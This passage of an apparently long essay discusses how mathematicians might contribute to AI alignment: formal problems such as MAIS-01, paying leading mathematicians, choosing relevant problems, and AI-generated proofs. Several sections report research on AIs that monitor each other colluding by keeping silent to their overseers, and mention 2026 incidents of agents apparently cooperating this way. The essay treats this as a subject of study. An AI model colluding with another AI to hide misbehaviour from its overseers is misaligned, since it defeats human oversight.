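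The problem also counts the length of a proof, not the time it takes to find one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 characters, so a program that tried them all would never finish in practice. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what their programs would do instead of running the searches.

### Three tests of relevance

Levine divides building an AI system into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. This suggests asking whether different answers to a problem would change what anyone does at one of those stages.

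MAIS-01 does badly on this test. If the proofs turned out to be short, a developer might worry more that two AIs checking each other's work would collude. But impractically long proofs wouldn't reassure the developer much, because the agents in the 2026 incidents presumably cooperated without proving any theorems. The answer would matter more to someone who writes negotiating agents as ordinary programs, who would then know how long a proof to allow for.

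Duclaux and colleagues came across an even clearer case of an interesting logic problem that hardly affects a conclusion about AI. The match-ups they left unsolved depend on how long a system's proof must be to show that the system has no contradiction derivable in n symbols or fewer. They simulated populations in which successful programs spread, first assuming that FairBot finds the proofs it needs and then assuming that it doesn't. Under the first assumption, 95.9% of the populations ended up cooperating fully, and under the second, all of them did.

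A second test comes from a commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, who wanted researchers to make problems tractable without losing all their relevance to AI. We can check this by looking for the original danger in a problem's formal statement, and it no longer appears in the statement of MAIS-01.

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents. They treat collusion as mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where "defecting" means reporting the other AI to its overseers. They proved that if each AI can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, and neither chooses its program at random, the only stable outcome is that both defect, as in the ordinary game. An AI can't make its silence conditional on the other's silence if it can't tell when the other has changed its behaviour. This is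 still a result about toy programs, but it suggests that developers could try to control how much AIs know about each other.

The Alignment Project suggests a more generous standard. In its call for work in complexity theory, it points out that entropy made information theory far more tractable, and suspects that formalising some intuitive ideas about AI security could have a similar effect. By this standard, a problem far from practice can still matter if solving it makes other problems easier. MAIS-01 only just meets this standard. An explicit bound would help with other arguments that apply Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, perhaps including arguments about whether an agent can trust its successor, but it would sharpen a known theorem rather than introduce a new idea, as entropy did.

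MAIS-01 is a good first problem for a logician, which is how Levine presents it, but solving it wouldn't make any current AI system noticeably safer.

### Has anyone asked Terence Tao?

On 8 June 2022, a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had tried to convince Terence Tao, probably the most famous living mathematician, to work on alignment. The idea had come up several times, but one participant knew of nobody who had tried.

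Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if Tao wanted to work on the problem. But every adviser he asked told him that money can't get people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. MIRI had already found that offering money didn't work particularly well on ordinary professors.

Supporters thought the idea was worth testing anyway, because donors had plenty of money and many researchers thought there was little time left. Nobody seemed to know how many mathematicians had ever turned down $10 million for a year's work. John von Neumann had sometimes done contract work for very large sums. Tao had done significant work on image processing, which suggested some willingness to work on applied problems. Another proposal was to offer $5 million for a year's work to people like Tao, perhaps including anyone with a Fields Medal.

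Others doubted that mathematical genius would carry over to a different kind of problem. Some thought Tao would ignore an email from a stranger and that another professor should write it. One commenter preferred to look for less famous mathematicians whose speciality matched a particular alignment problem. That seems sensible if you have such a problem, but somebody at MIRI told one participant that AI safety had no good mathematical questions ready to attack. A large offer might make a mathematician curious about the field but probably wouldn't make them change direction.

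That was the most serious objection, because money can't fix it quickly. But both sides mostly treated mathematicians' interests as fixed, when they can change, as Tsimerman's later did. Progress in AI may have done more to interest mathematicians than any offer could have in 2022.

### Puzzles and prestige

An alternative to paying mathematicians is to attract them with interesting problems. Critch tried this in *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), a list for mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists. He deliberately left out the argument for the problems' relevance because he thought people mostly take up problems they find interesting in themselves.

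The graduate student of 2022 was the kind of reader he had in mind. The student's moral values favoured working on AI safety, but the student couldn't keep working on mathematics that wasn't "cool". Aaronson had also needed a technical question before he would join OpenAI. In his paper on bounded agents, which came ten years before Tsimerman joined OpenAI, Critch thanks Tsimerman, among others, for checking his ideas and keeping him interested in the problem. This shows that a self-contained problem can get a number theorist talking about alignment, though it doesn't prove that the problem was why Tsimerman joined.

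The obvious risk is that people attracted by a puzzle will stay interested only in the puzzle. In 2026 a commenter asked whether the strategy had ever led anyone to take the broader argument seriously, or produced obviously useful work. The work of Duclaux and colleagues is a fairly good example of useful results. They settled a match-up that Critch and others had listed as an open problem, then studied how much AIs that monitor each other should be able to find out.

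Theoretical computer scientists may have the opposite weakness, which is choosing problems because they look important. A commenter on Aaronson's blog raised this concern, which people also connect with an essay by the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich. If the concern is right, theorists will relabel ordinary complexity theory problems as AI safety to attract money and attention.

The best reply is that a problem's value doesn't depend on why somebody chose it. Irving's later theorems about debate address a difficulty that arose when people debated physics questions, and they would be just as relevant if he had wanted only prestige. Levine asks mathematicians to choose problems for their importance. But funders need some way to distinguish real importance from apparent importance. They can ask what a developer would do differently given the result, and a good answer is harder to fake than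 a claim of importance in a paper's introduction.

### The warning of 2026

Xiaoyu He, the mathematician who wrote *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, worried less about which problems people chose than about how many were joining AI companies without having considered the risk of extinction. Private conversations had changed some colleagues' minds, but those conversations depended on existing trust. Xiaoyu He expected the same approach to be riskier and less effective with vague acquaintances.

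Xiaoyu He has also encouraged mathematicians to work on alignment, arguing that it consists of many connected problems with room for many kinds of skill. He compares this to the Second World War, when mathematicians contributed to cryptography, ballistics and operations research.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, was much less keen on a large influx of newcomers. Dai thinks humanity's technical ability far exceeds its strategic competence, meaning its judgement about what will help. In Dai's view, the people with the best judgement noticed the risk early, so average judgement falls as more people join, and an excellent mathematician who lacks it can make things worse.

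Somebody replied that the average may not matter, because institutions often let a few people with good judgement direct many others with technical skill. Dai answered that even the early researchers lacked the judgement for this, and gave as evidence a point that seems obvious in hindsight but that nobody wrote down until late 2025. Some safety problems are *legible*, meaning that company leaders and governments can recognise them, and others are *illegible*. Solving a legible problem may simply lead a company to release its AI sooner, while the illegible problems remain.

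Dai's distinction implies that mathematicians could hasten a dangerous release by proving a theorem that removes a known obstacle, or delay one by describing exactly a danger that nobody had noticed. Another commenter thought that mathematicians could contribute to Kosoy's agenda, ARIA's mathematical work or Resolution without the large downsides Dai feared. The strongest reply to Dai is Xiaoyu He's original observation that many of these mathematicians will work on AI whether or not safety researchers welcome them. Without any contact with those researchers, their strategic judgement is unlikely to improve.

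Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, doubts that newcomers can help much, for a different reason. MIRI used to say that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one. Benson-Tilsen would add that it is more a philosophical problem, about what minds are, than a mathematical one. He doesn't think anyone can feasibly "point people at the parts of the problem that matter". Few people seem willing to keep a large unresolved question in mind for years, and most drift towards whatever they can already see how to do. By his rough estimate, even three times the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution. He would like more scientists and mathematicians to work on increasing human intelligence.

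Benson-Tilsen admits that he may be deluded, and his own work is some evidence against his view. He, Garrabrant and others turned a vague idea of what it would mean to reason well about unproved statements into a definition, and now anyone with the right training can prove theorems about it. He could fairly answer that the definition doesn't tell an agent how to act, and that very few people could have come up with it.

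ARC has been more willing than Benson-Tilsen to hand out parts of its problem. In 2025 it submitted technical and conceptual questions about heuristic arguments to a list of open problems that Kumar and colleagues were compiling for ODYSSEY, an alignment theory conference. Its estimation contest was more ambitious, but the first phase rewarded methods ARC wasn't looking for. ARC wanted mechanistic methods but couldn't formally define them, so it scored entries on accuracy, and variations on sampling did best.

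ARC did better with its conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always keep their total error finite. The conjecture was precise enough for an OpenAI model to refute, and ARC learned something about its own agenda from the refutation. Handing out problems seems to work when a correct answer to the problem as written would help the person who wrote it.

### When machines find the proofs

AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so a well-posed problem may not stay open for long. Posing problems may now be the scarce skill, though that doesn't necessarily follow.

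The work of Duclaux and colleagues partly supports this. AI agents wrote most of the Lean code, but people designed the definitions and theorem statements. To understand what the results mean, a reader has to trust an existing logic library and read ten definitions, but can skip nearly all of the code. Lean can check every proof that uses those definitions, but it can't check whether they describe anything about real AI agents.

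But AI can formulate problems too, as it did for Levine's repository. Choosing the ones that matter is harder. MAIS-01 did poorly on the tests above but passed an AI's check for relevance to safety.

Alignment also needs new concepts, and it's less clear how good AI is at inventing them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes two ways of finding out. Timothy Gowers observed in August that AI's mathematical successes were mostly counterexamples, found by exploring paths that people would think unpromising. He wanted to see theorems proved by methods that are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight. Peter Sarnak would give an AI no outside theory and ask it whether a famous conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. He expects it to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that mathematicians built over decades. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis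 doesn't settle Sarnak's question, since the AI that found it had learned from the existing literature.

Gamburd is more concerned about whether people will understand the proofs. In September OpenAI's agents proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The proof took up 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote, nobody was publicly known to have read all of it. Training rewards a proof for passing the checker, whether or not a person can follow it.

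For some purposes in alignment, it wouldn't matter if nobody understood a proof. If the proof shows that a controller meets its specification, an engineer only has to understand the specification and trust the checker. But a proof that nobody understands is much less likely to produce a new concept that, like entropy, people can use on other problems.

AI that proves theorems quickly could still make people better at posing problems. A researcher could propose a definition, have an AI work out its consequences in a few days, and drop the definition if they were absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues had to derive the consequences of their definition by hand. With this help, a few people with good judgement could try far more definitions than before.

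Even if an AI could prove every possible theorem about debates in front of a deterministic judge, researchers would still need to know how real systems behave. None of those theorems would cover the possibility that a losing debater might gamble on a lie. The person who noticed that gap was thinking about what debaters do when they are losing.
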